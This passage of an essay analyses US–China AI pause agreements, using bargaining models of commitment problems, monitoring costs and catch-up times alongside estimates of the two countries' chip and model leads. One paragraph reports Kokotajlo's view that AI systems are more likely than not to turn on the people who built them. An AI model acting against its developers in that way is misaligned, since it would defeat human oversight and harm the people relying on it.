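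Compute would keep growing during the slowdown, so if the agreement collapsed, the race would resume at a faster pace than before. Kokotajlo therefore wants the two sides to agree that, if the deal fails, they will destroy any data centres built after it was signed. This would remove the extra hardware, but the published research would remain public, so the United States couldn't restore the lead it had when it signed.

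The threat of destruction also has to keep both sides honest, and it's a crude tool for settling ordinary disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* describes an episode in which a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators consider this dangerous and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban. The essay argues that neither government would put its economy at its rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle such disputes. China might even gain from mutual destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips. A Plan A author replied that an agreement with little structure is still better than having none, and invited the critic to suggest better rules. That seems a fair defence of the goal, but each government would still have to guess what it was signing.

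A more basic problem is that there may be no version that satisfies both governments. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A attracts China with the concessions Washington is most likely to reject, namely access to American algorithms and time for Chinese companies to catch up. An agreement that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. He thinks verification can't solve this, because the dispute is over what each side ends up with.

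Kokotajlo argues for American acceptance on the grounds that the United States would be protecting itself from its own AI. He thinks that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on the people who built them, and that superintelligence could help an American leader end democracy. If he's right, the United States gains a lot even from a tie. Nuclear weapons never posed either danger to their owner to nearly the same degree, so an American president could accept a worse exchange in AI than in missiles. But, as with the treaty against superintelligence, this argument only helps if the president believes it. Plan A itself estimates a 5–20% chance that the plan or something like it will happen.

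China's reasons for signing depend on its position in the race. Astral Codex Ten argues that China is losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The critical essay puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and doubts that a confident, rising China would accept such invasive inspections to escape a defeat it may not expect. The Plan A author who replied conceded that the argument for Chinese interest gets much weaker if China catches up, but added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side that is falling behind usually does. Still, the two countries may not want a deal at the same time. If Washington expects its lead to grow and Beijing expects to close the gap, each has a reason to wait.

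## Formal models of bargaining over a shrinking advantage

The leads that the United States and China might trade could all be smaller in a few years. Chinese companies may learn to make better chips, and American companies may find sources of minerals outside China. Each government therefore has to judge whether its rival would keep a deal after the balance changed, and whether trading now would bring better terms than waiting.

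### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. One of his explanations is the commitment problem. No court can enforce an agreement between states, so a state that will be stronger later can't convincingly promise to keep today's terms.

German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's growing army would let it press harder in the Balkans. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in return for peace. But Fearon points out that a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push anyway, because Austria would have had to accept it, so the promise wasn't worth proposing. Two sides can fail to agree for this reason even if neither is lying or unusually greedy and they understand each other's motives perfectly.

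Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. The rising state has a 40% chance of winning a war today and a 70% chance next year. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48 a year. If it waits, the rising state can expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 a year from a war and will accept no less in a settlement, which leaves the declining state 44. A patient declining state therefore prefers to fight now, although peace would leave 20 more a year to share. Even if the rising state gave up its whole share for the first year, that would not make up for a permanent loss of 4 a year.

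*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that, in general, this kind of bargaining failure occurs when the amount one side can get by fighting grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides together save by not fighting. In the example, the amount the rising state can get by fighting grows from 32 to 56, a shift of 24, while peace saves only 20. If its chance of winning rose only to 60%, the shift would be 16 and peace would hold. A gradual change is therefore easier to bargain over than a sudden one.

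The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and claims a significant risk of pre-emptive war shortly before one state develops it. In a trade over chips, the alternative to a deal is usually milder than war, because Washington can keep its export controls. But the reasoning still applies, since an American government that expects China to grow stronger has to ask what would make China keep its side of the deal afterwards.

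Chips make the problem harder because they also give the country that gets them more bargaining power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded that Finland give up some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. An American official could similarly worry that China would use its first shipment of chips to get better terms for the next.

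Building on Fearon's later work, Powell shows that concessions of this kind don't lead to war if power shifts smoothly. The weaker state gives up a little at a time and never has quite enough reason to fight, though it ends up no better off than if it had fought. Bargaining can fail if a small concession causes a jump in power, as when the next strip of land includes a mountain pass. Governments can reduce this risk by licensing chips in small lots. But power might still jump once China has enough compute to automate much of its AI research, and nobody knows how much compute that would take.

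Fearon also describes how a rising state can reduce its rival's incentive to attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. For this reason, European powers that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains. China could in principle limit its own chip production, but that would mean giving up the independence from American suppliers that it is trying to achieve.

### When to sell a wasting advantage

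A wasting advantage is a lead that its owner expects to shrink whether or not they trade it. Suppose that access to American chips is worth 8 to China today but will be worth only 4 next year, because Chinese chips will have improved. Suppose also that China pays the full value. If withholding the chips for a year is worth 3 to the United States, selling now brings 8 and waiting brings 3 + 4 = 7, so the United States should sell. If withholding them is worth 5, waiting brings 5 + 4 = 9, so the United States should wait.

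The United States should sell now if waiting a year would lower the price by more than a year of withholding is worth. Withholding can therefore be the better choice even when the advantage is shrinking. Suppose the price and the value of withholding both halve each year. If the price starts at 8 and the first year of withholding is worth 5, the United States should wait, because the price will fall by only 4. The next year the price will fall by 2 and withholding will be worth 2.5, so it should wait again. Since both values keep halving, withholding will always be worth more than the fall in price, and the United States should never sell.

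The assumption that China pays full value favours a sale. If the two sides instead split the value evenly, the price is 4 today and 2 next year. A United States that gains 3 from withholding then gets 3 + 2 = 5 by waiting, compared with 4 by selling now. Disagreement about the future can also prevent a deal. If American officials expect to sell for 6 next year, they value waiting at 3 + 6 = 9 and will refuse China's best offer of 8, even if the price actually falls to 4.

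The seller also has to consider what the buyer will give in return, and when. Access worth 8 today and 4 next year gives China 4 in the first year, 2 in the second, 1 in the third and so on. Suppose China agrees in return to limit its own AI work for four years, giving up 2 a year, and the United States gains the same amount. China comes out ahead in the first year and breaks even in the second. In the third year, it would be giving up 2 for access worth 1, so it would have reason to stop after delivering only 4 of the promised 8. The seller of a shrinking advantage should therefore ask for most of what it is owed early, or for something the buyer can't take back.

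A leader's promises can lose credibility too. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary paper, models a leader that wants a laggard to stay out of a dangerous technology race. If the leader offers regular payments, the laggard falls further behind while it collects them. Eventually it can no longer race effectively, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that expects this will refuse the offer.

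Stafford and Trager find that sharing technology can work where payments fail, because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its word. They compare this to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries receive help with civilian nuclear technology in return for not seeking nuclear weapons. When the rewards of winning are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small.

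### How a follower catches up

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies a different exchange, in which two countries both pause their AI development and either might secretly continue. His question is how long each has to respond to cheating. He measures AI capability on a scale from 0, a system that automates machine learning engineering, to 1, a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. With F for the leader's capability and B for the follower's, the follower's monthly progress is:

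progress = a × e^(γt) × φ(B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − B)

The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research. It starts from a base speed a, grows with the follower's research capacity at rate γ over time t, and speeds up as better models help with research, an effect represented by φ. The rest is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month and stops when the follower draws level.

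A six-month lag can take 12 months to close after the leader stops, because the follower gains less from diffusion as the gap shrinks. In a simplified version of the model, research speed is constant and the gap starts at 100 points. The follower at first gains about 16.7 points a month, which would have kept it six months behind a moving leader. About 3.4 of these points come from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion. Diffusion adds only 6.6 points a month when the gap has shrunk to 50, and 1.3 when it has shrunk to 10, so the follower closes the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. Closing the whole gap takes about 12 months.

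In the full model, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, and calculates the diffusion rate that makes them consistent. The 81% is therefore not a measurement of how much Chinese laboratories learn from American ones.

The time to catch up then shrinks during the pause, even if both countries comply and the American lead in models stays the same. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast. A country that starts cheating later therefore has more chips for the same task. The follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating at once, 8.61 months if it starts after a year, and 5.74 months if it starts after two years.

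### The cost of deterring a secret programme

The response window is the time a state has to react after its rival starts cheating. Gan first sets it equal to the follower's catch-up time, as if the leader could restart immediately. He then gives each country these payoffs:

- 2.5 if both pause
- 1.0 if both race
- 3.2 if it advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond
- 0.6 if it keeps waiting while its rival advances

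Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, and successful cheating is worth 2.2 more. If monitoring catches the cheater in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. With m for the average number of findings a month and w for the response window, the cheater escapes with probability e^(−mw). Honesty is at least as good as cheating if:

2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5, which means m × w ≥ 0.383

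Cooperation raises each country's payoff by 1.5 and monitoring lowers it by 27 × m, so neither country will accept an m above about 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives the critical response window, 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, deterring a cheater requires more monitoring than either country will accept.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain left for each country |
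|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

Cooperation is possible until month 18.9, less than a third of the way through the five-year pause in Plan A. This date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. Halving the cost reduces the critical window to 3.45 months and allows cooperation to last until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause. By then, a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart. Doubling the cost raises the required window to 13.79 months, but the countries have only 12, so the agreement can't begin.

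A slow reaction by the leader also shortens cooperation. If the leader needs one month to restart its programme, the last date for cooperation falls to month 14.8, and if it needs two, to month 10.9. Gan estimates that adding a verified promise by the follower to do as much safety research as the leader would extend cooperation to month 25.5, because it would make cooperation safer and so more valuable.

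These figures assume a modest standard of deterrence. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret programme has a 68% chance of succeeding, and detection is just likely enough that a government that considers only average outcomes gains nothing by cheating. A president would probably want more protection. Cutting a secret programme's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, at a cost to each country of 5.2 for a gain of 1.5.

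### Closer rivals have less time

In Gan's model, a rival that is closer in compute is harder to restrain. One might expect equals to agree more easily, since neither has to accept an inferior position and an even split of the gains is easier to defend at home. In the table, the follower stays six months behind but relies more on its own research and less on diffusion.

| Follower's own research relative to the leader's | Initial progress from diffusion | Months to catch up at the start | Last month of cooperation |
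|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 (main example) | 81% | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 | never |
| 1.00 (equal compute) | 0% | 4.4 | never |

A follower with the leader's compute needs only 4.4 months to make the progress that took the leader six, because both countries now have more chips than the leader had then. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times (12/4.4) as much monitoring as in the main example. This case assumes no diffusion, and the follower would catch up even sooner if it could also learn from the leader. Cheaper monitoring could still make the agreement work, because at half the cost the countries need a window of only 3.45 months.

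If the countries are equal in capability too, a cheater moves ahead on its first day, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating if any lead is decisive. If a cheater needs the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, cooperation can last until month 12.4, but if six months is enough, cooperation can't start.

Small leads mattered less under nuclear parity than they may in AI. Stafford and Trager observe that once a state can largely destroy its rival, it doesn't need to be able to do so twice, so a few extra missiles change little. The value of further AI progress may not level off in this way, so two countries with similar models could each see a small secret advance as the way to a large advantage.

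Expecting an equal outcome from a race does make a deal easier. Gan's main example assumes that each country would get half of the strategic control in a race. If the leader would get 55%, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and more reason to cheat, and the last date falls from month 18.9 to 10.8. At 60% it falls to 2.9. The easiest rival to make a deal with would therefore be one that is slow to catch up but still expects to do fairly well in a race. Those two traits don't usually occur together, and Gan doesn't model the connection between them.

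Giving China chips in exchange for restraint would therefore make that restraint harder to verify. The result also conflicts with Stafford and Trager's solution, which is to share technology so that the laggard stays close enough to trust the leader's promises. But a closer laggard leaves the leader less time to respond to cheating.

However, the United States may gain more time by keeping its methods secret than by withholding chips to slow the growth of Chinese compute. In Gan's main example, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it only to 13.3. This ranking depends on the assumption that the follower learns mostly from the leader. In the example, the follower's own research is only what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce. If Chinese laboratories do much more of their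 own research than that, chips matter more and China would catch up in less than 12 months.

### What Gan assumes and leaves out

Gan presents the dates as results of chosen inputs, not as predictions of how long a treaty would last. Besides the lag and the catch-up time, he takes from the AI Futures Project the 18 months that AI needs to go from 0 to 1 on his scale at full speed. He chose the payoffs himself and notes that no evidence supports particular values for survival and strategic control. He also made up the cost of monitoring. Readers can have some confidence that growing compute shortens the response window, but month 18.9 could easily be month 5 or month 30.

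The leader can cheat too, and Gan simply assumes that the follower would have 12 months to respond. If that response time also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation ends at month 12.4. The result also depends on the risk of catastrophe in a race. The payoffs are based on a 40% risk, but the scenario used for the other numbers implies about 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing, so its threat to race is not credible until safety research has made a race less deadly. Cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

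A more serious objection is that catching up may not matter so much. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6, even if it waits the full 36 months before restarting. Cheating is therefore worth the assumed 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it for cyberattacks or coercion before the leader recovers.

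The model also treats monitoring only as a financial expense for governments, although the secrets that inspectors learn may be the bigger drawback. It leaves out false alarms, renegotiation and limits on new chips. Leaving out chip limits probably makes the agreement look too fragile, because growth in compute is what ends cooperation. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation would end sooner, at month 10.9, so an agreement that slowed chip production should last longer.

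The two countries in the model also don't sell anything to each other. Gan's numbers can help a negotiator see how extra Chinese compute affects a pause, but the negotiator can't use them to calculate how many tonnes of minerals would make up for it.

### Racing with and without information

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study what rivals do when there is no agreement. Each of two states has a research capability, x, and chooses how much to invest in safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance in the race is x − s. The chance that state 1 wins is:

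P(1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × D))

Here D is state 1's lead in performance, and m is the decisiveness of the race (unrelated to Gan's m). With a lead of 0.5, state 1 wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and more than 99% of the time if m is 10. The winner then uses the technology, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for both states.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare races in which states know neither side's capability, only their own, or both. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Learning the rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous, because states that discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. Knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own, except when the race is highly decisive.

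Not knowing how far a rival has got can also be dangerous. During the Second World War, American officials put speed ahead of safety partly because they didn't know how far Germany had got with its atomic bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail.

Inspectors who verify an AI agreement would probably also learn how close the two countries are. In most races that knowledge should reduce the danger. But if the countries turn out to be nearly level and expect a small lead to decide everything, they might race more recklessly after the agreement breaks down than they would have without inspections. Gan also finds close rivals dangerous, but because they have too little time to respond to cheating, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues find that they have too much reason to cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues hold each state's capability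 fixed and let each state choose only once, so their model can't show when to trade away a shrinking lead.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models competition between states and finds more room for a mutual pause when the winner's advantage is smaller or when states are moderately unsure that anyone can build superintelligence. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models competition between companies. If the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, a company wants to stop only if its rivals stop. When companies can't properly observe each other, this becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out hoping the others will quit.

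### When both sides' leads are shrinking

The timing argument applies to China's advantages too. If the United States and its allies open mines and refineries, a Chinese promise to supply minerals loses value each year. China's surplus electricity gives it an edge in running data centres, but that edge would shrink if American companies built enough power plants.

Two advantages are easier to trade if they shrink at about the same speed. Suppose Chinese access to chips and American access to minerals are each worth 8 units today to the country that receives them. If the value of the chips halves every year and the value of the minerals halves every four years, then after two years the chips are worth 2 units to China and the minerals are still worth about 5.7 to the United States. China would then lose little by leaving the deal, so it could threaten to leave and demand better terms. If American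 refineries grew faster than Chinese chip factories improved, the United States would be the one demanding better terms.

Negotiators are more likely to agree when each side privately worries about its own advantage, because governments that are confident in their leads have a reason to wait. Either side can also weaken its advantage by using it. For example, each time China withholds minerals, it gives its customers another reason to pay for new mines.

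The country whose lead is fading faster will want a long contract on today's terms, while its rival will want a short one. But a long contract faces the commitment problem. The country whose lead is fading faster can protect itself by stockpiling early, but if its rival stockpiles too, both will soon have less to lose from breaking the deal.

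## Measuring the American lead in chips and frontier models

The case for trading the American lead in chips soon depends on whether that lead is shrinking, and measurements from 2026 differ even on its size. By one count, the United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, yet Chinese models trail the best American ones by only a few months.

### Shares of the world's compute

US firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10%, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by former Pentagon official Colin Kahl. Kahl cites no source, but his figures are close to those of the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

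The two pairs of figures measure different things. Kahl counts what each country's companies control, wherever it is located, while Epoch counts what is located in each country. If an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese laboratory, the chips are American by owner, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use.

Epoch measures compute in H100-equivalents, using the formula in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*:

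H100-equivalents = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

To estimate who owns the chips, its researchers work back from the revenue that Nvidia and other vendors report, then assign the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. They exclude smuggled chips from these figures.

Counting chips without weighting them by performance makes the American lead look smaller. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips by the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. Harithas used data from the research firm SemiAnalysis and left out smuggled chips and foreign clouds. About 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were models such as the H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with American export controls. An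 H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance but counts as a whole chip here, which explains much of the difference between this three-to-one lead and Epoch's seven-to-one.

The ratio is smaller still when measured by electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) put data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and 24 in China. They also note that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15. Nor do the figures show how much of that capacity powers weak chips, or servers that do no AI work.

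### Where China's compute comes from

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, the analyst Aqib Zakaria adds up China's compute channel by channel, to about the end of 2025:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
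| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total of 2.8 million is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold by then. Without the rented chips, it is 1.8 million, or 9%, which is close to the share Epoch estimated. A colleague of Zakaria's separately estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, though the colleague admits in ChinaTalk that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

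Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two indirect methods to estimate how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each sells. The first method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because the researchers can only guess what fraction of smuggling is detected, and they allow for anything from 10% to 80%.

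Trade statistics also suggest large flows. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If Epoch's middle estimate is right, an American negotiator who counted only legal sales and Chinese production would miss about a third of the chips in China.

Rented compute is even harder to count because cloud companies don't reveal how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is all the compute that cloud companies could have had left to rent out after supplying the leading American laboratories. The lower figure comes from rentals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to this figure.

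Some individual deals are large. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion agreement that gives the Chinese company Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Japan, equivalent to about 37,500 H100s. Tencent also has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

Chinese developers seem able to use this compute for large training runs. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. Zakaria doubts that large runs are feasible because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but a training run inside one Malaysian data centre needs little contact with Beijing while it runs.

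A bigger doubt is whether the rentals will last. They were legal in May 2026, but in November Washington began requiring permission to ship advanced chips to four Southeast Asian countries. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that Washington also announced it would clamp down on remote access worldwide. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, though existing leases can continue. Other governments and companies can therefore cut off more than a third of Zakaria's total.

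### Huawei's chips and the memory limit

Chinese chipmakers are winning their home market, but this may be simply because their strongest competitors can't sell there. The market research firm TrendForce expects Chinese chipmakers to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, while the foreign share falls from 34% to 21%, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Tom's Hardware, relaying the Financial Times, puts China's supply at no more than 3.5 million chips in 2026, against demand of well over 5 million.

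Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, or 6% at the high end of its range. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100. Weighted for performance, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million.

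Huawei's main strength is connecting chips. It plans to ship systems that join 8,192 of them, whereas Nvidia's fastest network joins 72. But data crossing such a large system passes through shared links that can become congested, and Huawei's software is years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The Chinese delivery company Meituan, however, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible.

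Huawei's main manufacturer, the Chinese company SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so it uses older machines and prints each layer in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. Harithas reported that Huawei was testing its own extreme ultraviolet machine and aimed for volume production in 2027. Epoch doesn't expect Chinese machines of this kind until after 2030.

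Memory limits Huawei even more in 2026. The best AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

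Epoch therefore also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The third row is the product of the first two. Chinese memory makers catch up a good deal by 2028, but Nvidia's chips improve so much that Huawei still produces only about 1% as much compute as Nvidia. If Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, its output would reach 11% of Nvidia's.

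The 1% figure is probably a little too low because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's units in 2026. Huawei's published plans don't include more of these chips, but it may change them if it can't get enough HBM. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch estimates that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

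### Is one large cluster enough?

Harithas argues in the CSIS paper that China needs only enough chips for one laboratory to match the best American models, so national totals are the wrong measure. He compares this to nuclear deterrence, in which a country can deter an attack with fewer warheads than its enemy. He thought China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. He expected China to fall behind in the long run, because a single frontier model could need millions of chips by 2030.

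The arithmetic partly supports him. If 100,000 H100s each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, together they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ in 100 days, enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens almost 60 times. The 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China could in principle form 18 such clusters. American compute is also more scattered than the national total suggests. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, less than a quarter of the worldwide total.

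But China seems to have trouble gathering its chips in one place. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company disclosures to estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the largest American one. The world's largest data centre had about that many in August 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the largest site's capacity has since doubled every seven months. If that continues, the largest site will have about 5 million H100-equivalents in early 2028, when Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 141,000. China may have larger sites that are harder to identify, and developers can link several smaller ones. Tencent's 100,000 leased chips would make a more powerful cluster than Horinger if they are recent Nvidia models, but they are outside China, where Washington has more influence.

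Harithas's argument covers training but not inference, which takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose 10 million people use agents that each process a million tokens a day, on a model with 100 billion parameters (invented figures). The service needs 2 × 10²⁴ operations a day. If an H100 averages 10¹⁴ operations a second, because it is often idle while data loads from memory, the service occupies about 230,000 of them continuously. With 100 million users it would need 2.3 million, more than China has at home.

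Chinese companies behave as though they are short of chips for running their models. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has discussed renting clusters of 8,000 or more advanced Nvidia chips in Europe to serve its users. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek's models mostly ran on Western hardware. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to Chinese laboratories, concluded that the compute shortage was holding them back.

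H100-equivalents understate China's capacity to run models. The unit measures arithmetic performance and leaves out memory bandwidth, which also matters for running models. The H20 has plenty of bandwidth, and Zakaria thinks the chip arguably beats the H100 at this work. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If each counted as one H100, his total for China would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million.

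Harithas's argument is therefore strongest when a government wants one excellent model, for example to find weaknesses in foreign computer networks. An American official who mainly fears such a model can't take much comfort from the seven-to-one ratio. But the national total matters a great deal if Beijing mainly wants AI throughout its factories and hospitals, as Kyle Chan believes.

### Why the lead in models looks so small

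Researchers usually measure the lead in models as a lag, the time between a leading model first reaching a given score and a follower first matching it. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by about four months since January 2026. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimates their lag at four to seven months on cyber tasks. The lag of open models is only a proxy for China's, since some Chinese models are closed and some open ones aren't Chinese. Neither estimate can include models that laboratories have built but not released.

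Other assessments rate China more highly. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge China to be level in models with the G7 countries and their partners, but call those countries dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that the Chinese models released around the 2026 Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the leading American ones.

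A lag of a few months is surprising for a country with a seventh of the compute. If the effective compute behind frontier models, meaning more chips and better methods together, grows tenfold a year, a follower using the same methods on a tenth of the compute should be a year behind. A follower only four months behind should have almost half the leader's compute. Chinese laboratories might keep the lag this short by concentrating their chips on a few models, learning from published research or distilling American models. The benchmarks may also miss part of the difference.

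A gap of a few percentage points on a benchmark can mean a large difference in practice. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 98% of the time and another 95%. If the task has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, the first model completes it 36% of the time and the second only 8%. Companies that hand long tasks to agents would pay much more for the first.

The American lead is much larger when measured by revenue. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Model quality explains only part of the gap. Chinese companies also charge less, a shortage of chips limits how much they can sell, and they may earn nothing when someone else runs their open-weight models. Revenue therefore understates how much people use Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models,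 four of the six most-used models in April 2026 were Chinese, according to Asia Society. But OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, and its figures leave out those who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Is the lead growing?

Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Even with that steady lag, chips improve so quickly that Nvidia's advantage in peak performance grows from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027.

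China's share of the world's compute is probably falling too. At the end of 2025, China had 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9% of the 20 million sold worldwide. Adding Epoch's 2026 estimates for Huawei and Nvidia lowers that share to about 8%, even if other Chinese chipmakers, imports and smuggling bring China another million. The share falls further if one includes Google's chips, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The trend could reverse after 2028, as Chinese memory factories expand.

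Washington could also shrink the gap by allowing chip exports to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the sale would raise China's total from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100 equivalents.

The trend in models is less clear. Kahl thought in January 2026 that the American lead was narrower than it had once appeared. Chinese models have since lagged by about four months, which gives little sign that the growing chip gap has widened the lead. If chips matter as much as the arithmetic suggests, the lag should grow as training runs get larger, particularly if Chinese companies lose their rented clusters. If the lag stays short anyway, the chip lead matters less than its size suggests.

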